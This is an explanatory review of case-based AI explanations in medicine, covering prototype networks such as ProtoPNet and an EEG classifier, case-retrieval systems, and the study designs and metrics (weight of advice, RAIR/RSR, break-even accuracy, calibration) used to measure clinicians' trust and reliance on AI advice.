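# Case-based AI explanations and their effect on clinicians' trust and decisions

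## What is a case-based explanation, and how is it supposed to help a clinician?

A case-based explanation supports an AI system's answer by showing earlier cases that the system judged similar to the current one. In medicine, the current case may be a scan, a brain-wave recording or a list of clinical findings, and the earlier cases usually come from patients whose diagnosis or outcome is recorded. Developers favour these explanations because doctors already compare new patients with patients they remember. *The clinical implications and interpretability of computational medical imaging* (2025), a review of AI for brain tumours, calls the method intuitive for that reason.

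Suppose a sonographer is estimating the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image, and an AI system puts it at 30 weeks. Next to the estimate, the system displays part of an older scan of a 30-week fetus and a heat map, which colours the regions of the image said to have mattered most to the model. The heat map alone would show her where the model had found something, but she would have to guess what it was. The older scan shows her what those regions resemble. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues built a system of this type in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), and they compare its explanations to a clinician's own memory of a 30-week fetus. Experiments have to settle whether the older scan improves the sonographer's estimate or only makes her surer of it. Understanding those experiments requires knowing how the system selects the older scan.

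### Two ways of producing the cases

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies a new case by measuring its similarity to prototypes. A prototype is a training case, or part of one, that the model has learned to use as a standard example. Deleting a few prototypes might therefore change the classification.

Similar cases retrieved from an archive are usually less closely connected to the model's answer. The model, often a "black box" whose inner workings nobody can follow, classifies the image. A separate search program then finds the archived images most similar to the new one, a method called content-based image retrieval. The model doesn't use the archive to classify the image, so deleting the archive wouldn't change its answers.

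*A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) describes an early design of the second kind. The black box was a neural network that predicted a drinker's blood alcohol level. To explain one prediction, the program altered the drinker's data slightly, one feature at a time, and recorded the network's prediction for each altered version. It then fitted a linear model to those results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the real drinker. The model's slopes indicate which features matter most for drinkers similar to this one, and the program used them as weights when searching the training data for the nearest real person.

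So the search did take some account of how the network behaved. Its stated aim was to find cases that "reinforce the black box's prediction". That is a reasonable aim for an explanation, but clinicians should know that the program chose these cases because they support its prediction. Other retrieval systems may fetch the nearest images regardless of diagnosis, so the clinician also sees any whose diagnosis differs from the AI's.

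### How a prototype network computes its answer

The phrase "this looks like that" comes from *This Looks Like That* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), in which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced a network called ProtoPNet. They had medicine in mind and mention radiologists who compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images, but they tested the network on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models.

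ProtoPNet begins with feature extraction. An ordinary image-recognition network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers (128, 256 or 512 of them, depending on the version). Patches with similar content should end up with similar lists. The network then measures how far each patch lies from each prototype, which is itself such a list, and converts the distance into a similarity score:

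$$s_j = \max_{z}\,\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here $p_j$ is the $j$-th prototype, $z$ ranges over the image's patches, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when the match is perfect. The score is large when some patch is close to the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance to the closest patch grows. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the best-matching patch counts, and the network can outline that patch on the screen.

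The last step is a weighted sum. Each prototype has a weight for each class, and the score for class $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,s_j$$

A standard function, softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker gets a similarity score of 6.499 to a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 to a prototypical wing. The model multiplies each of the species' prototype scores, including these two, by its weight and adds the results. The total for "red-bellied woodpecker" is higher than the total for any other species.

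Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, which the network learned during training. They trained it so that every picture had at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species and none close to a prototype of another. Then they moved each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species. The network can therefore display a prototype, because each one is now identical to its description of a piece of an actual photograph. The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for the others, and a final round of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling out other species. Compared with the same networks without prototypes, ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on the birds, and it did slightly better with two of the six underlying networks.

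*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, gives three reasons researchers regard them as interpretable: the final step is a simple sum, the sum uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes correspond to meaningful parts of the data. The third is an assumption about what people will recognise in the pictures, which the arithmetic cannot guarantee.

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype network for electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain. Intensive-care units use EEG to detect seizures and the seizure-like patterns that can also harm a patient. The network sorts 50-second recordings into six classes: seizure, four kinds of periodic or rhythmic pattern, and "other". Each prototype is a whole recording, whereas ProtoPNet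 used patches of pictures.

The longer preprint of the study, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns* (2022), gives the details. The feature extractor turns each recording into a list of 1,275 numbers. There are 45 prototypes, five for each class and one for each of the 15 possible pairs of classes, since many recordings fall between two patterns. The network measures similarity by the angle between two lists:

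$$s_j=\cos\theta_j=\frac{f(x)\cdot p_j}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert p_j\rVert}$$

where $f(x)$ is the list for the new recording. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. (The preprint multiplies the cosine by 64, which makes the final probabilities more decided without altering the ranking of the prototypes.)

Barnett and colleagues print a picture of their full interface at work on a recording that the network classifies as lateralized periodic discharges, sharp waves that recur at regular intervals on one side of the brain. The interface displays the three nearest prototypes with a similarity, a class weight and a contribution under each:

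| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for the predicted class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

Each prototype's contribution is its similarity times its weight. Multiplying the displayed numbers for the last prototype gives 0.416 rather than the contribution shown, presumably because the interface rounds them. Together the three prototypes add about 1.14 to the score for the predicted class. The prototype that looks least like the patient's recording contributes the most, because its weight is higher. A clinician who looks only at the pictures would probably mistake the top one for the main reason.

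The screen also leaves out 42 prototypes that count towards the class score, some with negative weights, so the three contributions shown are only part of that score. A clinician can follow the arithmetic from the similarity onwards, but not the ordinary neural network that produces the 1,275 numbers. Barnett and colleagues concede that a clinician still has to infer how much features such as amplitude or the distance between peaks contributed to the similarity. There is a separate dispute about the faithfulness of such displays, meaning how closely they match what the model computed.

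### Early case-based reasoning systems

Case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by looking up a similar old one, long predates neural networks with built-in prototypes. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* (2021), list examples from 1983 onwards, including a 1997 cancer diagnosis system that displayed similarity scores for matching features. These systems normally take their answer from the retrieved case, by finding the most similar past patient and predicting the same outcome. In this respect they are more like prototype networks than like a black-box model with an image search added to it.

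Designers of case-based systems thought that explaining a prediction would take almost no extra work. David Leake, one of the field's main authors, wrote in 1996 that actual prior cases give the user "compelling support for the system's conclusions". As far as Gates and Leake know, *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003) reports the first test of this idea with human subjects. The 37 participants read predictions about whether a drinker leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit and rated how convincing each was. Some predictions came with the case of a similar past drinker, others with a rule, and others with no explanation. Participants rated cases significantly more convincing than rules.

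That result prompted much later work, but the participants were not clinicians and made no decisions. A persuasive explanation can also raise ratings of how convincing a prediction is, whether the prediction is right or wrong. A follow-up by Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, described a system that added an estimate of its own confidence and a text about the differences between the two cases. When confidence was low, it also displayed a case that supported a different prediction. In a preliminary test with 12 people, the notes of caution seemed to reduce users' confidence. It is at least as plausible that the notes worked as that they were flawed, since people should be less confident in a prediction after learning that it is uncertain.

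The same group in Dublin then worked on a decision-support system for hospital emergency physicians, who have to decide whether to admit a child with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the airways in small children, or send the child home. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham (2006) hypothesized that doctors would accept such a system more readily if they could see the basis of its recommendation. They concluded that the explanations made their system more useful to practitioners.

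Donal Doyle argues in his thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, that the most similar patient is often a poor explanation, and that a better one lies between the present patient and the point where the decision would change. The system chose its cases this way. *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) includes a sample printout for a patient aged 1.2 months, for whom the program recommends admission. It presents a child of 1.8 months whom the hospital had admitted even though that child had responded better to treatment. The argument is that if that child needed admission, the present patient needs it more. The printout also lists evidence against this argument, such as the patient's higher oxygen level before treatment.

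The physicians who had treated the children and two specialists rated these printouts, for 109 cases in all. They agreed moderately well on the recommendation but hardly at all on whether the explanatory case was useful. The two specialists' ratings of usefulness matched no better than chance. The study could not show whether the printout changed anyone's decision, because Walsh and colleagues deliberately held it back until the physician's next shift to avoid influencing the treatment of real children. This was a sound precaution, but it means the study collected opinions about usefulness, which are weaker evidence than decisions.

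Gates and Leake report that when Keane and Kenny surveyed systems that use cases to explain neural networks, they found fewer than five with adequate user testing. In *Cases are King* (2023), Gates, Leake and Wilkerson returned to the alcohol predictions and, as in older studies, collected ratings, this time from 89 participants. They chose the scenarios so that about half of the predictions were wrong, but didn't tell the participants. Adding the most similar case with the opposite outcome, which might help a person see how easily the prediction could have gone the other way, lowered the ratings for goodness, convincingness and trust.

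### From explanation to better decisions

Most of this work rests on a chain of assumptions, each of which can be wrong. Nicolson and colleagues state the chain as their hypothesis: explanations raise users' trust, trust leads them to rely more on the model, and relying on it improves their performance. Barnett and colleagues start from the same belief when they write that black-box models suffer from a lack of trust and adoption among clinicians.

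Explanations may not raise trust. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Researchers mostly measure reported trust, which people rate on a scale. When Nicolson and colleagues added explanations to their model's estimates, the ten clinicians' average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. With so few people, that change could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations raise trust. The researchers suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the explanations showed them that the model did not look at the image the way they did.

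Clinicians who trust an AI more do not necessarily rely on it more. Reliance is how far the AI's advice changes a person's decisions. A doctor may trust a system but overrule it because she is sure of her own reading, or distrust it but follow it because it is late and she has nothing better to go on. An experiment on prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues, cited by Nicolson and colleagues, found no correlation between how useful clinicians said the explanations were and how far the explanations changed their decisions.

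The effect on decisions matters most to patients, and relying on the AI improves decisions only when the AI is more accurate than the clinician on the case at hand. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is more accurate and not following it when it is less accurate. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, or less accurate than one's own judgement, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right, or more accurate. An explanation that raises reliance across the board will reduce under-reliance but also increase over-reliance. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) illustrates the risk of over-reliance. In its two experiments, with 349 people, similar cases made a classifier's mistakes look more correct.

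Past cases can also improve a clinician's decision without affecting her trust in the AI, because a case with a known diagnosis is itself medical information. A clinician who has half forgotten what lateralized periodic discharges look like can relearn it from the example on the screen, and may even use the example to see that the AI is wrong. Advocates of case-based explanation often have this benefit in mind as well, and it would be a real one. But a good atlas could provide the same benefit, so an experiment has to separate it from the benefit of seeing the AI's answer.

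### What an experiment has to compare

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases under different kinds of assistance. Studies of case-based explanations can use four conditions. Clinicians can work unaided, see the AI's answer without an explanation but sometimes with its confidence (the answer-only condition), see the answer with similar cases, or see only similar cases.

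Many studies compare unaided clinicians with clinicians who see both the AI's answer and the cases. This measures the effect of the whole package, which a hospital considering buying it will want to know, but not how much the cases contributed. If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, they will improve by copying its answer, even if the cases don't help. The EEG study has this design. Its participants saw a bar chart of the network's class probabilities next to a single prototype, but not the fuller screen with the three contributions. They rose from 47% to 71% correct with this assistance, but we can't tell how much of the 24-point gain came from the chart and how much from the prototype.

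To isolate the effect of the cases, an experiment has to compare the AI's answer alone with the same answer plus cases, using the same model and the same patients, and showing the AI's confidence in both conditions or in neither. Cunningham and colleagues had such a comparison in 2003, since some of their predictions came without an explanation, but their study had no decision to measure. Nicolson and colleagues made the comparison and also measured decisions. Their ten clinicians judged 65 images at each of three stages, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and the explanation.

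Comparing a cases-only condition with unaided work measures how much the atlas helps on its own, not how much it helps alongside the AI's answer. Once that answer is on the screen, the cases may add nothing, because the two often carry the same information, and they may do harm if they make a wrong answer look right. Even without the AI's answer, the cases can amount to a prediction, as when all three neighbours shown are labelled "seizure".

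Even the right comparison must be run carefully. If every participant sees the explanations last, as in the study by Nicolson and colleagues, the effect of the cases can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. The EEG study guarded against this by randomly assigning participants to start with either the assisted or the unaided round, with two weeks between rounds. (Of the eight who finished, three had started with assistance and five without.) Extra pictures also take time to look at, and clinicians may do better simply because they look longer. A control group that received irrelevant cases would show whether this explains the improvement. Average results can also mislead. If the cases make clinicians more likely to accept the AI's answers, both right and wrong, average performance will improve on a test set where the AI is nearly always right, but the same display could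 do harm in a hospital where the AI errs more often.

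## How should trust in an AI system be measured?

Researchers who report that an explanation raised "trust" may have recorded what clinicians said about the system, whether they changed their answers, how quickly they agreed or how sure they felt. These measures cover both attitudes and behaviour, but none of them shows by itself whether clinicians followed the AI when its answer was better than their own.

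### Rating scales

A rating scale is the right instrument for some purposes, such as finding out whether doctors dislike a system. A doctor who dislikes a system may never open it, and an experiment can't measure this if it always shows her the AI's answer.

Researchers run into trouble when they compare trust ratings across studies or treat a rise in them as a success. For their review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) found ten experiments and surveys on explanations and clinicians' trust. Eight used questionnaires, but the questions differed widely and the scales ranged from five to ten points. One used radiologists' confidence in their own reading of knee images as a marker of trust in the AI. In the largest, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, the belief that an AI's results were explainable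 correlated with stated willingness to trust it.

Half of the ten studies reported that explanations increased trust, but none tried to establish how much trust the system deserved. Without that, readers can't tell whether a rise from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale is an improvement. It probably is if the AI is right 95% of the time and the clinicians had been ignoring it, but probably not if the AI is right 60% of the time.

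Ratings would still be useful if they predicted behaviour. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), the prescribing experiment mentioned earlier, tested this with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor read the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor had four practice patients and then twelve that counted, spread over four conditions. In one condition, the doctors saw only the patient's data. In the others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five features of the patient that had contributed most to the AI's classification.

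In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, seeing an AI's suggestion shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what they prescribed using the data alone. The shift was 85 millilitres an hour when the suggestion came with an explanation. Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained suggestions. Their general enthusiasm for AI, reported beforehand, also did not significantly predict how close their doses came to the AI's. The researchers conclude that self-reports are of doubtful value for judging explanations.

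This is good evidence against using such ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour, but it has limitations. The explanation was a list of features, and showing doctors a similar patient might have had a different effect. Doctors also counted as following the AI if they prescribed something near the AI's dose, even if they would have chosen that dose anyway. This adds noise to the measure, which would make a real but modest correlation harder to find.

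Other experiments have found a connection between reported trust and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and intended reliance followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so the scale accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the AI's explanations tended to report more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less. A similar past case is both an explanation and evidence, so it could raise or lower reported trust.

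In the gestational-age study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their errors more when explanations appeared (a correlation of −0.74 between rated helpfulness and change in error). The correlation is strong, but it comes from ten people, and the researchers examined many other possible predictors. It also concerns accuracy, whereas Nagendran and colleagues measured how close clinicians' doses were to the AI's. Together, these results suggest that what clinicians say sometimes matches what they do, but too loosely and unpredictably for a questionnaire to replace a record of their decisions.

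### Agreement, switching and speed

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It needs only one decision per case, but a clinician can match the AI without relying on it, because competent judges tend to agree. In the gestational-age study, clinicians gave estimates inside the AI's range 35% of the time before they had seen that range. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that a final decision cannot show reliance when the person's first decision already matched the AI's advice.

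Comparing agreement rates between two conditions is more informative than a single rate, provided that the patients and the AI stay the same. If clinicians agree with the AI on 70% of images when they see only its answer and on 80% when they also see similar cases, the cases have probably increased reliance on the AI. These figures alone don't show whether the additional agreement was with correct or incorrect AI answers.

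Researchers can also measure the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first decision after seeing the AI's advice. This excludes agreement that would have happened anyway. But it counts a switch away from a correct diagnosis the same as a switch away from a wrong one.

"Simple trust" combines agreement with decision time. It divides the degree of alignment with the AI's advice by the seconds spent considering it, so a large positive value means quick agreement, a large negative value means quick disagreement, and a value near zero means a slow decision either way. The measure is meant to detect reliance without verification. When its designers applied it to chest X-rays, physicians showed higher simple trust with explanations that marked regions on the image than with those that showed a prototype image, whether the advice was right or wrong.

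Speed doesn't reliably show whether a clinician has checked the AI's answer. An experienced radiologist may verify a collapsed lung in three seconds, while a junior doctor may look at it for thirty and then defer to the AI. Part of any gap in simple trust may also come from the explanation's format, since comparing two whole X-rays takes longer than looking at a boxed area. The measure is most useful for identifying when clinicians may be accepting answers without checking them. Their accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong can then confirm this or rule it out.

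### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as a fetus's age or a dose, a person can go part of the way towards the AI. Weight of advice measures how far:

$$\text{WoA}=\frac{\hat y_1-\hat y_2}{\hat y_1-\hat y_m}$$

Here $\hat y_1$ is the person's first estimate, $\hat y_2$ the final estimate and $\hat y_m$ the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, 0.5 that they moved halfway to the AI's, and 1 that they adopted the AI's. A negative value means that they moved away from the AI's estimate, and a value above 1 means that they moved past it. This measures reliance, because it describes how far the person's estimate moved, although many papers present it as a measure of trust.

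The formula becomes unreliable when the clinician's first estimate is close to the AI's, because the denominator approaches zero and a trivial change produces an enormous weight. Nicolson and colleagues therefore leave out images for which the two estimates were within a week of each other. This is sensible, but it means that weight of advice applies only when the clinician and the AI initially disagree, so it can't show whether an explanation made a clinician more confident in an answer she already shared with the AI.

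Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which every clinician moves halfway toward the AI's advice, or from one in which half copy the AI and half ignore it. These two problems call for different remedies.

People's estimates also vary from one occasion to the next, and the formula can count this variation as the AI's influence. In the gestational-age study, at least 24 hours separated the unaided estimate from the assisted one. Suppose a sonographer estimates 190 days on Monday and would have estimated 200 on Wednesday without help. If the AI's estimate is 205, the formula attributes that ten-day change to the AI. The bias usually runs in the AI's favour, because an extreme first estimate tends to be followed by a more moderate one, which is likely to be closer to an accurate AI's estimate. A group that estimates twice without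 advice would show how large the bias is. It matters less when testing whether explanations add anything, because it inflates the weight whether or not explanations are shown.

### Appropriate reliance on a numerical estimate

Weight of advice also ignores the truth. Nicolson and colleagues add it with a rule that asks two questions about every estimate. Did the person end up closer to the AI's number than she began? And was the AI's error smaller than the error of her first estimate? In symbols, with $y$ for the true value, she relied on the AI if

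$$|\hat y_2-\hat y_m|<|\hat y_1-\hat y_m|$$

and the AI was the better judge if

$$|\hat y_m-y|<|\hat y_1-y|$$

A clinician's reliance on an AI is appropriate if she moves closer to the AI's answer when, and only when, the AI was better than she was. She over-relies if she moves closer when it was no better, and under-relies if she doesn't move closer when it was better.

Take two fetuses, both with a true age of 210 days:

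| | Fetus A | Fetus B |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate (error) | 190 (20 days) | 212 (2 days) |
| AI's estimate (error) | 205 (5 days) | 227 (17 days) |
| Final estimate (error) | 200 (10 days) | 222 (12 days) |
| Weight of advice | 10/15 = 0.67 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Type of reliance | Appropriate | Over-reliance |

Both times, the sonographer moves her estimate ten days towards an AI estimate that is fifteen days from hers. This halves her error for fetus A but multiplies it by six for fetus B. A study that reported only the mean weight of advice would not show this difference.

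Comparing the AI with the person doesn't require a cut-off for calling the AI's estimate right or wrong. For a continuous quantity, any cut-off (for example, within three days or within seven) would be arbitrary.

Nicolson and colleagues' definition of over-reliance counts a one-day shift towards the AI's estimate the same as adopting that estimate completely. It also depends on the direction of the shift and not on the accuracy of the final estimate, so it can class a good decision as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 210 days, a sonographer first estimates 206, and the AI estimates 216. Her error is four days and the AI's is six. If she then settles on 210, she is exactly right, but the rule classes her decision as over-reliance because she moved towards the less accurate estimate. When two estimates err in opposite directions, their average is often better than either, so the rule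 will sometimes mark down the clinicians who use an AI most skilfully. Nicolson and colleagues state that their definition does not assess whether the estimate improved, so anyone who uses it should also report the change in error.

### Two ratios for yes-or-no decisions

Most diagnoses are not numbers. A nodule is malignant or it isn't, and a clinician either accepts the AI's answer or keeps her own. For such decisions Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that use only the cases on which the person's first decision and the AI's advice differ. They call the ratios relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

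$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person keeps her own right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

Perfect reliance gives a score of 1 on both measures. A person who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse.

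A hypothetical experiment with 100 cases shows why both ratios are necessary. The clinician and the AI are both right on 50 cases, only the AI is right on 30, only the clinician is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Alone, the clinician would get 60 right and the AI 80. The example assumes that she never changes an answer the AI agrees with. Her ratios are 0.70 and 0.40 when she sees only the AI's answer, and 0.90 and 0.20 when she also sees similar cases.

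| Right at the start | Cases | Right at the end, answer only | Right at the end, with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 79 |

When similar cases accompany the AI's answer, the clinician's accuracy rises from 75% to 79%, but the share of AI errors she resists, among those she could have resisted, falls by half. With the answer alone, she accepts 70% of the AI's advice when it correctly disagrees with her and 60% when it wrongly disagrees. With similar cases, she accepts 90% and 80%. The gap is ten points both times, so she has not become visibly better at telling good advice from bad. She follows the AI more often, which raises her accuracy because this AI is right in three out of four disagreements. A paper that gave only the accuracy figures would report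 that case-based explanations help and omit her greater acceptance of wrong advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation and can lead to contradictions. Suppose a doctor with no opinion of her own follows an AI that is right nine times in ten. Her choice is sensible every time, but the usual definition counts it as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong, even though she couldn't have known that it was. The framework instead treats reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation. It then formally distinguishes between the loss from following recommendations too often or too seldom and the loss from being unable to tell which ones to follow.

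In the invented experiment, a clinician who could not tell good advice from bad would do best to accept all of it and would get 80 cases right, while one who could always tell would get 90. Seeing similar cases raised the clinician's score from 75 to 79, most of the way to the 80 she would get by accepting all the advice. If an explanation only brings clinicians closer to that score, the hospital could get the same benefit by telling them how accurate the AI is.

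Real experiments have produced similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw explanations based on features (99% confidence interval for the difference: 0.3% to 32.9%). The people who saw examples also kept their own answer against wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1.0% to 24.6%). Because the intervals are wide and the two comparisons use different groups, the results can't be used to weigh the gain against the loss. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if examples mainly made advice more persuasive.

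A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, these results should not be taken as evidence that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

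### Break-even accuracy

Whether the gain of four points would survive in a hospital where the AI errs more often can be calculated. Suppose that adding an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by $G$ on the cases where the AI is right and lowers it by $L$ on the cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, the overall change is

$$\Delta = aG-(1-a)L$$

This is zero when

$$a=\frac{L}{G+L}$$

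which is the break-even accuracy. Above it the explanation helps on average, and below it the explanation does harm.

In the invented experiment, the AI was right on 80 cases. The clinician got 71 of these right with the AI's answer alone and 77 when she also saw similar cases, so $G$ is 6/80, or 0.075. On the 20 cases the AI got wrong, she went from 4 right to 2, so $L$ is 2/20, or 0.10. The break-even accuracy is 0.10/0.175, or about 57%. An AI that is right 80% of the time is well above this, but one that performed well at the hospital that trained it and drops to 55% on another hospital's scanner is below it.

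The formula counts all mistakes equally, but in medicine some mistakes do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong answer from the AI does three times as much damage as missing a right one, $L$ is multiplied by three, and the break-even point becomes 0.30/0.375, or 80%. The two extra failures then do as much harm as the six extra successes do good, so the four-point gain brings no net benefit.

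The calculation also assumes that $G$ and $L$ stay the same when the AI gets worse, but both could fall if clinicians notice repeated errors and begin to discount the AI's examples. $G$ and $L$ also depend on the patients, because an explanation cannot help much on cases that clinicians already get right. Break-even accuracy is a rough way to apply a laboratory result to a clinic. It is useful because it requires researchers to publish $G$ and $L$ separately.

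### Confidence and accuracy

All the behavioural measures so far record the clinician's final decision. But doctors also act on how sure they are, and an uncertain doctor orders another test or asks a colleague. Her confidence is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers she calls 80% certain are right. A rise in confidence is not an improvement by itself. In the gestational-age study, confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but errors did not fall significantly.

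Clinicians' confidence in their own answer is also different from their confidence in the AI's. The second matters more for appropriate reliance, and the direct way to measure it is to ask them, case by case, whether the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, did this at a Japanese university hospital. Twenty physicians read 20 written cases drawn from real patients, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI that takes medical histories. They had three minutes per case to offer up to three diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list included the correct diagnosis in half of them. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

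When the AI's list included the correct diagnosis, clinicians judged the list correctly 87 times out of 100. When the diagnosis was missing, they noticed only 36 times out of 100. In total, they approved the list 151 times, though it deserved approval only 100 times. Most of their errors, 64 of 77, were approvals of lists that lacked the correct diagnosis, a pattern hidden by the overall accuracy of 61.5%.

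Asking physicians to judge the list didn't help them diagnose. Those who had to judge it got 41.5% of the cases right and the others 46%, a difference that chance could explain with only ten physicians in each group. The physicians who had to judge did much better on the cases where they judged the list correctly (54.5%) than on the rest (20.8%). Sakamoto and colleagues count this as evidence that calibration contributes to accuracy. It may, but the list included the right diagnosis in 87 of the 123 correctly judged cases, and the statistical model did not adjust for that. Physicians should do better when the list includes the right diagnosis, whatever they think of the list.

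Measuring calibration also requires more data than most experiments with clinicians collect. To check whether clinicians who say they are 80% certain are right 80% of the time, researchers need dozens of answers at that level, preferably from each clinician. With 20 cases, researchers can measure little more than yes-or-no judgements of the AI's answers.

### What researchers measure in practice

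Two reviews published in 2026 counted which measures studies of medical AI use. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Only 57 measured trust explicitly. Of those, 41 relied on self-report and 19 on interviews or similar material, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI, and 6 used some measure of calibration. (Some studies used several methods.)

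The studies' findings reflect how they measured trust. The most frequent result, in 28 of the 57 studies, was increased trust, confidence or willingness to use the system. Eleven studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and ten described harmful mismatches, such as accepting wrong recommendations or dismissing alerts. Only six studies used a calibration measure, so at least five of the eleven must have relied on less direct evidence, such as improved accuracy. As the worked example showed, accuracy can improve even while clinicians get worse at rejecting the AI's errors.

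*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence with a dedicated instrument, 24 found an increase. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 found an improvement. But only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two of those found that they did, and in both the researchers had designed the explanation for that purpose.

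These tallies count studies without weighting them by size or quality, and the median study had ten clinicians, so 24 out of 33 does not mean that explanations raise trust 73% of the time. The tallies do show which outcomes researchers have measured. In 21 of the 51 studies, they did not measure whether the explanations changed diagnostic behaviour. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI's output, which is a reason to discount self-reports of understanding as well as of trust.

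Outside medicine, researchers have more behavioural measures but little agreement about them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and kept 22 of 729 search results. They sort the definitions into three "views". Ten studies use what they call the traditional view, ten use the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a "dominance" view, which asks whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. The first two classify the eight possible sequences of a yes-or-no decision like this:

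| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Wrongly holds firm |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Rightly switches |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Wrongly switches |
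| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Rightly holds firm |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

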